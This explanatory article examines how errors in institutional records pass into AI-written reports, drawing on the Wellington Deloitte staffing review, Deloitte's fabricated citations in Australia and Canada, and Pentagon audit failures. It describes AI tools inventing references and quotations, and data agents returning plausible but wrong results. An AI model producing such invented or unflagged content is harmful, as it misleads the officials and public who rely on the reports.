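# How fluent AI-written reports can hide errors in institutional data

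## How institutional records become an AI-written report

Institutional data are the records an organisation keeps to run itself, such as payroll, case files, ledgers, and registers of patients or property. Governments, hospitals and companies have long reused these records in reports to managers, ministers and the public, and many now have a language model do part of the analysis and much of the writing. The records often contain errors, which can carry over into the finished report whether a person or a model writes it. People disagree about whether the fluency of machine-written text makes these errors harder to notice. The concern arose in Wellington, New Zealand, in 2026, when the mayor said that AI had written much of a council staffing review already known to contain a double count, according to RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026).

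### From the record to the decision

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many patients missed a follow-up appointment last year. It would use the names, dates and clinic codes that a clerk had already typed into the booking system to run the clinic. A catalogue of errors from the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, starts from the fact that such records weren't collected to produce statistics. It lists data-entry slips, wrong codes, and editing errors, which people introduce while trying to correct something else. An accurate record can also measure the wrong thing. For example, family doctors' records include people who stay in England for a few months, while population statistics are meant to count residents of twelve months or more.

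An analyst then extracts a copy of the relevant fields for the relevant dates. The copy includes any duplicates in the records, so a patient who registered at the hospital several times may appear several times. It also goes out of date as clerks continue to correct the live system.

To learn the patients' ages or districts, the analyst has to join the appointments to another register. This can produce what the ONS calls false matches, which link records of different people, and missed matches, which fail to link records of the same person. The program can finish running despite either error. Statisticians look for these errors indirectly, for instance by searching the joined data for patients with a hospital readmission dated after their death.

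Someone then filters and counts the records and calculates rates from the counts. A language model turns the results into prose, a member of staff reviews the draft, and a manager acts on the report, for example by hiring staff or closing a clinic.

How much of this work a model does varies a great deal. *Data Agents* (2026), a survey of systems in which language models work on databases, covers cleaning and joining data as well as analysis and report writing. "AI-written" may therefore mean that a model drafted some paragraphs around an analyst's figures, or that it did everything between the database and the draft. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes scientific research in which AI does the analysis and writing under human direction, while people remain responsible for quality control and accountable for the results. If a hospital divides the work this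 way, its reviewer is accountable for figures that the AI computed.

### How a language model reads records

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. It writes a report piece by piece, basing each piece on the request, the material supplied and the text it has already written. This process does not tie the quality of the sentences to the quality of the data, so the model writes as fluently from a duplicated register entry as from a correct one.

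The simplest way to give a model records is to put them into the prompt, the text it receives. Letters and case notes go in as they are, but a table must first be turned into a sequence, usually row by row, and the order can strongly affect the model's accuracy. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) gave three small models the same 256-cell tables written out by row or by column, and asked for one cell each time. On tall tables of 64 rows and 4 columns, accuracy was 42 to 54 percentage points higher with the row layout. On wide tables of 4 rows and 64 columns, it was 35 to 59 points higher with the column layout. The wrong answers were mostly real values from elsewhere in the table, such as a figure for the right employee but from the wrong column, so a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell that it is wrong.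 Large current models may well handle tables of this size. But with a model of any size, as *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025) points out, a long table, or several at once, may exceed the input limit, and the system may then cut some of it off.

For exact lookups, Ma and colleagues recommend database queries or similar tools instead. The model writes a short program, typically in Python or SQL, a database language, and a computer runs it over the full table. The arithmetic is then reliable, but the program may not answer the question the user asked. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) imagine an analyst who wants to know which region had the highest average revenue per active customer over the past quarter, excluding trial accounts. A system can confidently name a region even if it totalled the revenue instead of averaging it, or included the trial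 accounts. They also put 100 database questions to one small model. In the plainest set-up, 84 of its queries ran without error, but only 20 returned the right result. Dutta and Moharir kept the set-up deliberately simple, and systems built for this test score higher, so the rate is of little use as a forecast, but it does show that a successful run is weak evidence of a correct answer.

When there are too many records to give the model in full, a retrieval system searches them and passes on the passages or tables that seem closest to the question. The model never receives anything the search misses. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, survey all these methods and warn that letting a model pick out the relevant cells can lose information. They also point out that a table may not explain what its columns mean, a problem that no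 method removes. For example, answering one test question about basketball requires knowing that the heading OREB stands for offensive rebounds. Payroll and hospital systems are full of such headings, and a model that lacks the local definition may guess a likely one.

### Four ways for the report to be wrong

Faults from these steps fall into four kinds, which the hospital example can illustrate.

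| Failure | Example | Result of checking the report against the records |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | The register lists 40 patients twice, and the report counts them twice. | The two agree. |
| Wrong calculation | The question was about patients, and the query counts appointments. | A correct recalculation gives another number. |
| Lost caveat | An analyst noted that one clinic sent no data for March, and the report omits the note. | Every sentence agrees, and one is missing. |
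| Fabrication | The report blames the increase on a staff shortage that no record mentions. | Nothing supports the sentence. |

A source error is any fault in the records before a model reads them, such as a duplicate, a gap, a stale entry or a wrong definition. Wrong calculation includes using the wrong rows or the wrong join as well as the wrong formula. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) describes a search pattern that was meant to find a book's year of publication but picked up part of its ISBN. The agents in that benchmark generally chose the right data but made mistakes in planning or carrying out the computation. A caveat is a statement that limits a claim, for example by naming missing data or a small sample.

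Wrong calculations are often silent errors, which look like normal results and give no sign that anything failed. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined an existing data-analysis agent that had attempted 1,054 tasks, focusing on 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of those failed runs, about 70%, the agent had returned a normal-looking wrong result. In one case, a join dropped a whole year from the data and the analysis continued. In another, the agent was supposed to place two top-five rankings side by side, but it paired every entry in one with every entry in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows.

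The errors discussed here are source errors, wrong calculations and lost caveats. In each case, the AI-written report rests on real records and can look exactly like a sound one. Fabrication, often called hallucination, is content that the model invents. It is a serious fault and has drawn most of the public attention, but it has a different remedy, which is to compare each sentence with the source and remove whatever has no support. Researchers call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses this distinction to define its task as checking faithfulness. A report that counts 40 patients twice because the register does so is faithful, so it passes a comparison with the source even though the count is wrong.

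The system in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) condenses clinical data, symptoms and medication records into a short narrative for clinicians. Its typical failures included invented values and confused dates, and the developers now show the source data beside each summary. A clinician can catch an invented value by comparing the two, but the same limit applies here, because an error in the record will appear in both. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists who judged AI and human summaries of medical literature asked that a summary not carry wrong information forward "if the source was wrong". This is harder because it requires knowledge from outside the source.

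Source errors and fabrications are not always clearly distinct. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines failures in a single personal-assistant system and describes cases in which the model turned a fault from an earlier step into a fluent, plausible story. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". The model invents the content, but the earlier fault causes it to do so, and a blank field in a register could have the same effect. Because the study covers one system run by one person, it cannot show how common this is.

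### Masking and the chain formula

From here on, masking means that readers catch a given source error less often in a polished AI report than in ordinary human work on the same data. Researchers can test for it by taking records with known errors, varying only the form of the report, and counting how many readers in each group find the errors. The table experiment by Ma and colleagues used a similar design, although its readers were models. The cells, question and answer were identical within each pair, so only the layout could account for a difference in accuracy. A collection of faulty AI reports, however large, cannot establish masking, because people might have produced equally misleading reports from the same records.

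"Form" covers more than style. An analyst's version may have a question mark beside a doubtful total, or a covering email about problems with the March data, and the model's version may have neither. A stricter experiment would give both groups the same figures and caveats and vary only how polished the writing is. If readers of the more polished text still missed more errors, the difference would be due to the writing style.

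It helps to put the whole path into one expression. An error reaches a decision unnoticed with probability

s(1 − r)(1 − f)(1 − c)

where s is the chance that a figure rests on a source error, r the chance that a person or a program repairs it, f the chance that the report flags an error left unrepaired, and c the chance that the reader catches an error that the report did not flag. Each is conditional on the step before. The c in the formula therefore concerns only errors that have already slipped past repair and flagging, and these are probably the harder ones. An experiment with easy planted errors would make readers look better than they are. The formula also assumes that a reader notices every flag, which is generous towards flags in appendices.

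Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of figures rest on a source error (s = 0.3), 20% of those are repaired (r = 0.2), 30% of the remaining errors are flagged (f = 0.3), and readers catch 25% of the unflagged ones (c = 0.25). Of every 1,000 figures, 300 start with a source error, 240 still have one after repair, 168 of those carry no flag, and 126, or 12.6% of all figures, get past the reader. If f and c both rise to 0.5 while s and r stay the same, that share falls to 6%.

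Auditors have long reasoned this way. They treat the risk that accounts contain a significant misstatement as the product of inherent risk and control risk, as TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* explains. Inherent risk is roughly s, and control risk, the chance that the organisation's own checks fail, is roughly 1 − r. When that product is higher, PCAOB's *AS 1101*, an American auditing standard, requires auditors to lower the risk of failing to detect a misstatement. Similarly, reports based on worse records need better flagging and closer reading. If s doubled to 0.6 in the example, f and c would both have to rise to about 0.49 to keep the result at 12.6%.

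The masking claim is that a model flags fewer of the faults that an analyst would have flagged, which lowers f, or that readers catch fewer of those that remain, which lowers c. Readers may catch fewer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which experiments have measured in other settings. The claim does not concern s, which is settled before the model is used, or r, because a repaired error is no longer there to hide. If f and c both dropped to 0.1 in the example, 19.4% of figures would be used in a decision with an unnoticed error.

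A model might also do better than people on r and f, which could reverse the effect. It can compare every row of a register with every other, which few analysts have time to do. Some evidence on how well AI finds errors comes from scientific papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system available by June 2026 found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. A lost caveat is also an omission. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 faults it reported in a sample of published papers.

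Neither result gives a value for f, because the systems were told to look for errors, while a model writing a report on missed appointments has a different task. A paper also explains its methods in a way that a payroll extract does not. Litvak did not measure false alarms or compare the systems with human reviewers. Still, given scores like these, it is unsafe to assume that f is lower for a model than for a tired analyst, and a small increase in f would offset a lot of careless reading. If f were 0.4 instead of 0.3 in the original example, c could fall by half, to 0.125, without letting more errors through.

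## A council staffing report traced back to its data

In August 2025 Matt Prosser, the new chief executive of Wellington City Council, commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review how the council worked and where it could save money. The review cost 435,000 New Zealand dollars, and the council released it that November as *Future Fit Pōneke* (Pōneke is a Māori name for the city). News coverage focused on its finding that the council had 330 more staff than it should. According to RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025), Deloitte measured this by the number of full-time employees per 1,000 households. The firm estimated that the reduction would cut 18.5% of employees and save an average of $33.9 million.

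If 330 jobs were 18.5% of the total, Deloitte had counted about 1,784 staff and thought about 1,454 would be enough. These figures are probably full-time equivalents (FTE), where two half-time employees count as one.

Nine months later, the council set out the report's errors in a meeting paper. It described the assumptions behind the 330 as "inherently flawed", RNZ reported, and gave 284 as a more accurate number. The council did not adjust that number for other assumptions that might also be wrong.

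### The faults in the data

Two of the faults below, the double count and the old comparison data, were known before the meeting. The council's paper added the other two. The last column is an inference from the nature of each fault.

| What Deloitte did | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Counted current employees again under vacant roles | Raises the staff count, and so the excess |
| Used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group for lower taxes | Could raise or lower the excess |
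| Costed every employee at a full-time salary, whatever their hours | Raises the staffing bill, and so the saving |
| Assumed that a role with "project" in its title was a duplicate job | Raises the excess if Deloitte treated these roles as surplus, lowers it if Deloitte left them out of the count |

The double count could have arisen because employers usually keep separate lists of positions and people, which do not match one to one. Suppose a team leader is covering for a manager who has left. The team leader still holds the old position, and may also appear against the manager's, which is officially vacant. Anyone who adds the filled positions to the vacant ones then counts one person twice. This was a source error that Deloitte passed on if the council's extract already listed people this way, but a wrong calculation if Deloitte created the overlap by joining two clean lists. The public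 accounts do not show which it was, and redoing the count from the same extract would expose only a wrong calculation.

The age of the comparison data could matter just as much. Wellington City Council's *Te Pūrongo ā-Tau Annual Report 2023/2024 Volume 1* gives a total workforce of 1,939, down 6% from 2,065 the year before. If staffing at the comparison councils had changed by the same proportion since the data were collected, the benchmark of 1,454 would be off by nearly 90 positions, more than a quarter of the supposed excess. Without newer figures for those councils, nobody can tell whether the benchmark would be too high or too low.

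How staff are defined adds a further difficulty. Kāpiti Coast District Council (2026) reported 414 full-time equivalent staff in response to a request that excluded employees of council-controlled organisations, the separate bodies through which some New Zealand councils run services. Kāpiti Coast has none, so its figure covered everything it did. A council that had moved its pools or venues into such a body would report fewer staff in response to the same request, even if just as many people ran them.

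Costing part-timers at full salary distorts the staffing bill rather than the number of people. Someone who works half-time in a job with a full-time salary of $90,000 costs $45,000, but Deloitte's method would have entered $90,000. The council also said that Deloitte had overstated staffing expenses by $21.5 million. RNZ doesn't report how much of that came from part-timers and how much from employees counted twice.

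Errors in the number of positions and their average cost compound when someone multiplies the two to estimate a saving. If Deloitte multiplied 330 positions by an average cost, that average was about $103,000, and the whole payroll came to about $183 million. Subtracting $21.5 million from that payroll and using the council's count of 284 positions lowers the saving from $33.9 million to about $26 million. This is a rough calculation, and the true reduction depends on how Deloitte built its estimate.

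### Why a small counting error grows

Excess staff is a small difference between two large numbers, the headcount and the benchmark, so a small percentage error in either can become a large percentage error in the excess. Suppose a consultant counts 1,800 staff against a benchmark of 1,600, but only 1,730 of those staff exist. The 70 nonexistent employees make the headcount 4% too high and the excess 54% too high, at 200 instead of 130.

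In general, if S is the real number of staff and B the benchmark, an error of p per cent in the count becomes an error of

p × S / (S − B)

per cent in the excess. In the constructed example the multiplier is 1,730 divided by 130, or about 13. It rises as the organisation gets closer to its benchmark. With a benchmark of 1,700 the true excess would be 30, and the same 70 phantom employees would turn it into 100. So the method is least reliable for organisations that are staffed roughly as they should be.

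Errors in the benchmark have a similar effect. If the correct benchmark is 1,600 and old data put it 4% too low, at 1,536, the calculated excess grows by another 64. With the miscount, that brings the excess to 264, twice the true figure, although neither input is off by more than about 4%. The two errors would largely offset each other if they ran in the same direction. For example, a consultant who overstated both staff and benchmark by 4% would overstate the excess by only 4%. That can happen when one person counts every organisation in the same way in the same year. Wellington's comparison relied on older data that a different organisation had compiled, so there was little reason to expect the errors to offset each other.

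Judging by the council's correction, the real case was milder than the constructed one. If the whole drop from 330 to 284 came from the staff count, the real number of staff was about 1,738. A count 2.6% too high would then have made the excess 16% too high, a multiplier of about six. Most of Deloitte's surplus remains after this correction, but it may not remain under a better benchmark, which would have to account for the age of the data and whether households are a sensible measure of a council's work at all.

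### What is known about AI's part

The mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview in September 2026 that "large chunks" of the report were "written by AI". RNZ noted that he did not say how much, or which sections. The week before, a Deloitte spokesperson had said that the firm uses "AI-enabled tools where appropriate" and that a person has to sign off any analysis, findings and conclusions. The spokesperson said the firm was satisfied with the report's conclusions, but neither confirmed nor denied that AI had written large parts of it.

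The council workers' union went further in PSA's *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026), where its national secretary, Duane Leo, complained of "an AI-penned report that was based on incorrect and outdated information". Both halves of the phrase have some support, but there is no public evidence that AI caused the data errors. Little was talking about the writing. Analysts were counting people twice and using old tables long before language models existed. But a model might equally have matched the lists or chosen the comparison data here, and Deloitte has not said which tools it used for which steps.

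The case also could not establish masking, even if a model had written every sentence of the report, because there is no analyst's report on the same data to compare it with. Wellington does provide a record of what actual readers noticed and when.

### What readers caught and what they missed

On the day of release, PSA (2025) called the report "a flimsy PowerPoint presentation". Leo said that Wellington provides services many other councils don't, such as social housing, and that 22,000 extra people come into the city every day for work. The number of households is a poor guide to the demands these commuters make on a council. He also said Deloitte had warned in the small print that its assumptions needed validating and that nobody should rely on them for decisions.

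Prosser was also cautious. He called the report a "diagnostic snapshot" in Inside Government's *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report* (2025) and said the council now had to test Deloitte's views and work out what was realistic. Green MPs Hernandez, Paul and Genter wrote an open letter asking the mayor to rule out the cuts. They repeated the union's objections to the benchmark and doubted that AI could replace the staff, as Deloitte had partly assumed it would.

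All this is evidence against full masking. Whatever part AI had in the writing, readers could still see that the comparison was crude, and Deloitte had attached a warning. Yet none of these critics mentioned that the staff count itself was wrong, although the union had every reason to look for faults and its members worked at the council. They criticized what they could judge from the report and their knowledge of the city. In the chain formula, the chance of catching an unflagged error, c, was high for the benchmark and apparently close to zero, at first, for the duplicates.

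The warning was only partly useful because it covered every assumption equally, which gave readers no reason to check the staff list before the household figures. A note beside the 330 saying that Deloitte had not reconciled the staff count with payroll would have helped far more. General warnings also tend to be left out when others report a finding. On the day of release, RNZ put the 330 in its headline and mentioned the small print only in a quotation from the union.

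The same news story also left out a smaller caveat. RNZ reported that the council had only 20% of its contracts in its central management system. Deloitte had written that council staff "estimate" the share at about 20%, wording that Wellington City Council (2026) later quoted in a letter. Readers of the story could not tell that the figure was an estimate.

An outsider checking Deloitte's figures against public ones could easily have missed the double count. Deloitte's percentages imply 1,784 staff, fewer than the workforce of 1,939 in the annual report for 2023/24, so someone who made this obvious comparison might well have concluded that Deloitte had counted too few. The published number is probably higher because it counts people rather than full-time equivalents, and because it is older.

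It is also unclear whether the 330 figure led to any action. The council had already removed 58 roles in the months before the report came out. In September 2026 it decided to abolish 141 roles in three departments and create 94, a net loss of 47 jobs. The union says the council justified this by its budget. Only the report's finding on contracts plainly led to action. Little, who dismissed the rest of the report as "frankly, just a waste of time", thought this finding was useful, and by May 2026 the council was testing a new central system for recording its contracts.

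### Fabricated references and duplicate rows

By then Deloitte had been in trouble over AI in two other countries, for a fault that outsiders could find much more easily. In Australia, the firm had reviewed the government's use of automated penalties in the welfare system, and Christopher Rudge, a law lecturer, found up to 20 errors in the first version of its report. 1News' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025) recounts that the first error he noticed was a nonexistent book credited to a real professor of constitutional law at Sydney University. The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI* describes how he realised that Deloitte was citing his colleagues in support of conclusions that did not fit their work. The report also contained an invented quotation from a judge, with her name misspelt.

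Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee and disclosed in the revised version that it had used a generative AI system. According to a note in that version, reproduced in Willison (2025), the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations. That is possible, since an author can delete a false reference without changing the argument, but deleting a duplicate employee from staffing data changes the results calculated from it.

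The second case was a Deloitte report on health staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars. It cited at least four papers that do not exist, according to The Peak's *Deloitte fills provincial report with AI hallucinations*, which credits the discovery to The Independent, a local news outlet. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, notes that some of the invented studies carried the names of real researchers. Official scrutiny was slow to follow. Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, reports that Deloitte helped the government draft its reply to The Independent's investigation.

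Journalists and academics caught these faults because a reference points to something public. Anyone can search a library catalogue for the title or ask the supposed author. The check works the same way whatever the report's subject and however well it is written.

Nothing outside an organisation would reveal a duplicate in its staff list, and official information laws may not help much either. In 2026, a member of the public asked Wellington City Council for details of contractors who in effect worked as staff. The council refused because it had no single register of its contracts and would have had to ask more than 40 business units individually. It added that contractors' daily rates were likely to be commercially sensitive and that naming their managers would raise privacy concerns.

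Payroll is better organised than that, but the privacy objection would be stronger. A council could meet that objection by removing names and employee numbers before releasing the list. A reader then could not tell whether two rows, perhaps with different job titles, belonged to one employee or two. To make the duplicates visible, the council would have to replace each employee's name and number with a code that stayed the same in every row for that employee.

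## What auditors find in institutional data

Nobody outside Wellington City Council could check its staff list, but an auditor can demand such a list, question the people who keep it and compare it with bank payments. Auditors have examined government records this way for decades, and their findings give some idea of what a model's input is likely to contain.

### How auditors judge data

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its guide for checking other people's data, *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), has three tests. Data are complete if the relevant records and fields are present and sufficiently filled in, accurate if they reflect the facts they are supposed to record, and applicable if they validly measure what the audit is about. A hospital's booking system could list every appointment correctly and still fail the applicability test if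 managers used it to count the patients who had given up on treatment.

GAO's auditors decide whether particular fields in a database can support a particular finding, not whether the whole database is reliable. They accept errors so small that a reasonable person who knew about them would not doubt the finding. A staff list with a double count like Wellington's is probably good enough for estimating average pay, but not for estimating a surplus. An organisation that connects its databases to a general AI assistant cannot judge in advance whether the data is fit for purpose, because it does not know what people will ask.

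The guide also requires auditors to assess whether a figure is reliable, even if it came from somebody else's report. Attributing the figure to its source, a common shortcut, does not replace that assessment.

A newer rule for auditors of American companies covers electronic documents, such as purchase orders, that a company received from outside and passed on to its auditors. It applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) explains that auditors must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. They must then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls over its handling. They may skip this test if they see no more than a remote chance that a change has made the information unreliable. The test concerns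 only alteration, so an invoice that was wrong when it arrived would pass if nobody changed it. Under ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, auditors who use information that a company produced itself must obtain evidence, where necessary, that it is accurate and complete.

These duties bind auditors. A manager who asks a model for a staffing report has no such obligation.

### Controls, balances and opinions

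Suppose a payroll system rejects any employee number already in use, and a manager has to approve each new starter. These are internal controls, the routine checks that keep errors out of the books. Auditors can test controls, for instance by trying to enter a duplicate number, and if the controls work, auditors can rely on them and examine fewer records. They can also check figures directly, which is called substantive testing, by matching entries to contracts and payments or by counting goods in a warehouse. A direct check shows whether a figure was right on a given day, while a working control also gives some reason to trust next month's figure.

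An audit ends with the auditor's opinion. A clean or "unmodified" opinion means that the accounts are fairly presented in every respect that matters. A qualified opinion means that there is a major problem but that it is confined to one part of the accounts. An adverse opinion means that the misstatements are both large and widespread. A disclaimer of opinion means that the auditor did not have enough evidence to judge, though the figures may still be largely correct.

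Auditors also report material weaknesses, which GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2025) defines as control failures that leave a reasonable possibility that a significant misstatement will not be prevented, or will not be corrected soon enough. In the chain formula, a material weakness suggests a low chance of repair, r. The value of s cannot be estimated from it, although unrepaired source errors tend to build up.

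### The Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense is the only one of 24 major federal agencies that has never received a clean audit opinion. It has undergone a full audit every year since fiscal 2018. *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee in May, lists a disclaimer of opinion for every year up to 2025.

More than 1,600 auditors worked on the Department of War's 2025 accounts and found 26 material weaknesses. The inspector general's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (DoW OIG, 2026) sorts these into three groups: ten concern management and the tracking of assets, ten concern accounting, and six concern computer systems. One of the accounting weaknesses is that the department changes entries without documents to show that the change was needed or correct. Such adjustments came to more than $859 billion in the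 last two quarters of the year. That sum is the value of the changes, not of missing money, but anyone who later queries the ledger will see an ordinary balance.

Many of the faults are old. Auditors issued 2,485 findings in 2025, and 1,911 of them repeated findings from earlier years. They had reissued 622 every year since 2018, and 929 had no repair date. The drop in material weaknesses from 28 to 26 doesn't show that the records got much better, because the department closed one by documenting why it could leave a set of foreign military sales accounts out of its statements, and the other was consolidated with the rest.

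In its 2025 report, GAO calculated that these weaknesses directly affected $2.1 trillion of reported assets, or 50.3%, and $146.9 billion of liabilities, or 3.4%, for fiscal 2024. Those assets carry a higher risk of misstatement but are not necessarily misstated. GAO added that the most pervasive weaknesses may affect everything on the balance sheet.

GAO also had to calculate the 50.3% from the department's own figures, which auditors had been unable to verify. The inspector general had confirmed two significant misstatements that year, both of them omissions. One left out the foreign sales accounts, which would have raised one category of unpaid bills by 40.8%. The other left out F-35 fighter programme property, whose value was still undetermined a year later. The true total needed to calculate the percentage correctly is therefore unknown.

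Audit reports seldom describe individual bad records, but Army officials described some in Reuters' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* (2026). When vehicles were sent for maintenance, staff sometimes typed the letter O instead of a zero in the serial number. The maintenance system then registered a new vehicle, so the Army appeared to own more trucks than it did. Property records contained figures with extra zeros, which can distort how much a base gets for repairs. The books also listed stock that had already been used.

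The Army found these errors after it pulled data from many systems into one and officials could compare the records. The extra zeros had gone unnoticed because nobody had cross-checked the data before. This counts in favour of the new technology, which raised r in the chain formula. The Army now hopes machine learning will flag recurring mistakes, such as the letter O, before they reach the accounts.

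### The plan for 2028

By law, the department must obtain a clean opinion by 31 December 2028. Early in 2026, it decided it could not repair its controls in time, so auditors would instead test the largest balances directly, using large manual samples and AI tools where they helped. Khan warned that under this plan the department would give key control repairs a low priority for at least two years.

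Jules Hurst, the department's chief financial officer, defends the delay on practical grounds. He calls it "not feasible" to modernise every system in two years and thinks that trying could hold up the audit (Vincent, 2026, *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*). He still wants to fix the weaknesses in the long term. Meanwhile, the department copies data from 70 critical systems into a central store, the War Data Platform, where software matches transactions across systems and looks for sources that contain errors.

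His colleague Tom Harker, a deputy chief financial officer, added that staff do not have enough time for all the testing. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to lean on AI to achieve audit goals* (2026), he describes software that finds the invoice behind a transaction, extracts the date and amount, and packages them for auditors, who use their own AI tools. Harker called direct testing "non-value-added work" because it helps with the audit but doesn't give managers better information for their decisions.

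Khan's main objection is that if the department supports its balances by hand without improving its controls, it may get its audit opinion and still lack reliable information for running itself. He also warned that pressure to pass the audit could tempt people to cut corners, and that parts of the department that stop publishing their own accounts will become harder to scrutinise.

The method has had only one large trial so far, at the Marine Corps, which received clean opinions for fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025. For the 2023 opinion, auditors made more than 70 site visits and tested about 26 million assets. The Corps still has seven material weaknesses, three of them in its computer systems. It holds only a little over 1% of the department's assets, and Khan doubted that auditors could find enough trained people to do the same for the Army, Navy and Air Force. The department expects to spend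 $1.7 billion on the audit in fiscal 2027.

In November 2026, the Pentagon failed its ninth audit in a row. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that 14 of the department's 25 separately audited parts passed, up from 11, and that these hold 56% of its assets. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), the department's own announcement said that the figure included opinions it only expected to receive in January and February. The Reuters story doesn't mention this, and an AI-generated summary above it mistakenly added that 14 parts had passed "for the first time".

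The 56% also makes the records look better than they are. In fiscal 2024, parts of the department with clean opinions held 42.8% of its assets, but the Military Retirement Fund alone held 38.9%. A pension fund's investments are much easier to confirm than spare parts. The parts of the department with clean opinions held 2.1% of the inventory on the balance sheet that year.

*Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities* (Sampson, 2026) reports that a few days after the Pentagon failed its audit, the inspector general ranked achieving a clean audit and eliminating fraud among the department's most pressing challenges. A private accounting firm will conduct the department-wide audit starting in fiscal 2027.

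### What a clean opinion would say about the records

A clean opinion in 2028 would have some value because auditors cannot give one while they know of a significant uncorrected misstatement, so the department would have to fix the largest errors. Some of that work improves the records themselves. More than 300 contract auditors are checking stock in warehouses around the world, and Hurst credits them with closing gaps between the F-35 parts in the field and those in the records.

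But the opinion would cover totals on one date, and a report usually needs something more specific. Suppose auditors regard errors below 1% of total assets as too small to matter, a threshold chosen only for illustration. On assets of $4.7 trillion, that is $47 billion. The register could omit every truck at one base, and the error would still be far below that threshold. Errors can also cancel out in a total. If the register lists one depot's stock under another depot's name, a report on either depot will be wrong even though the total is correct.

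Sampling also limits what auditors can find. If they draw 300 records at random and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are wrong. (With an error rate of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 good records in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) That may be enough for a balance sheet, but in a register of 26 million items, 1% is 260,000 bad rows. A sample drawn from a register also can't include items missing from the register. To find those, auditors have to pick objects in the warehouse and look for their records. Khan pointed out that the department has not even kept a complete list of its transactions for auditors to sample from.

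The War Data Platform, the central data store, has already received its own clean opinion. According to the Department of War, the independent examination of the platform's controls covered 17 November 2025 to 30 June 2026. This is useful evidence that the platform handles data properly once they arrive. But if a clerk typed an O for a zero in the maintenance system, a platform that copied the data perfectly would also copy the error.

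A clean opinion reached through direct testing would support a report on the department's total assets. It would give much less support to an AI-written answer about how many working trucks a base has, and very little a year later if the controls were still weak. The inspector general similarly says that direct testing can lead to a clean opinion while material weaknesses remain, but that without strong controls the risk of misstatements goes up again.

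### Records outside defence

Other governments' data have similar problems, although few audits measure how often individual records are wrong. In *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025), the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that too much government data was of poor quality and locked in outdated systems. It cited an official estimate that 28% of central government systems were outdated in 2024. This figure does not directly measure error rates, because an outdated system can still hold accurate records.

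One of the clearer measurements comes from policing. In *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), inspectors compared crimes that the public had reported to forces in England and Wales with those the forces had recorded. They estimated that 19% had gone unrecorded, rising to 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence. Recording has improved a great deal since then, but the example shows how uneven gaps distort the mix of crimes in the data. If violence had made up 20% of reported crimes, it would have made up only about 16.5% of recorded ones. An analyst or a model could have calculated that share correctly and still been wrong about what police were dealing with. The crime register alone would not have revealed the error, because it had no entries for the missing crimes.

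Organisations sometimes know about faults in their data that users are unaware of. GAO's *DATA Act* (2019) examined the spending data that 96 federal agencies had submitted to a public website. It found that quality had improved since the previous review but that problems remained with completeness and accuracy, and it called for further action to disclose known limitations. Anyone who downloads such data, or has a model do it, gets no warning about those limitations.

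### Which faults show in the data

What matters for an AI-written report is whether anyone could find a fault from the extract alone. The audits include faults at both extremes.

| Fault | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Blank field | An asset with no location entered | Looking at the record |
| Wrong magnitude | Extra zeros in the Army's property data | A range check if the value is absurd, otherwise a second source |
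| One item under two identifiers | Trucks with an O typed for a zero | A search for near-identical serial numbers |
| Unsupported adjustment | Part of the $859 billion | A request for the documents behind the entry |
| Missing record | Unrecorded crimes, F-35 parts | A search that starts from the event or object |
| Stale entry | Army stock that somebody had already used | A new count |

The blank location is a constructed example, and the others come from the audits. A program that reads every row can be good at finding the first three faults, probably better than a person, if somebody asks it to look. Wrong magnitudes are harder to catch than they seem. An extra zero turns a barracks of 20,000 square feet into one of 200,000, which is far too large for a barracks but normal for a warehouse, so the check works only if the extract includes the type of building.

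A stale entry may show no sign of being wrong. Suppose a depot correctly recorded 40 engines in March. By September, mechanics have fitted 15 of them, but nobody has updated the system. The entry still has a valid part number, a sensible quantity and the right format, and it agrees with every other system that copied it. The only clue would be the date of the last count, if the depot records it and the analyst includes it in the extract.

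## How language models handle flawed tables

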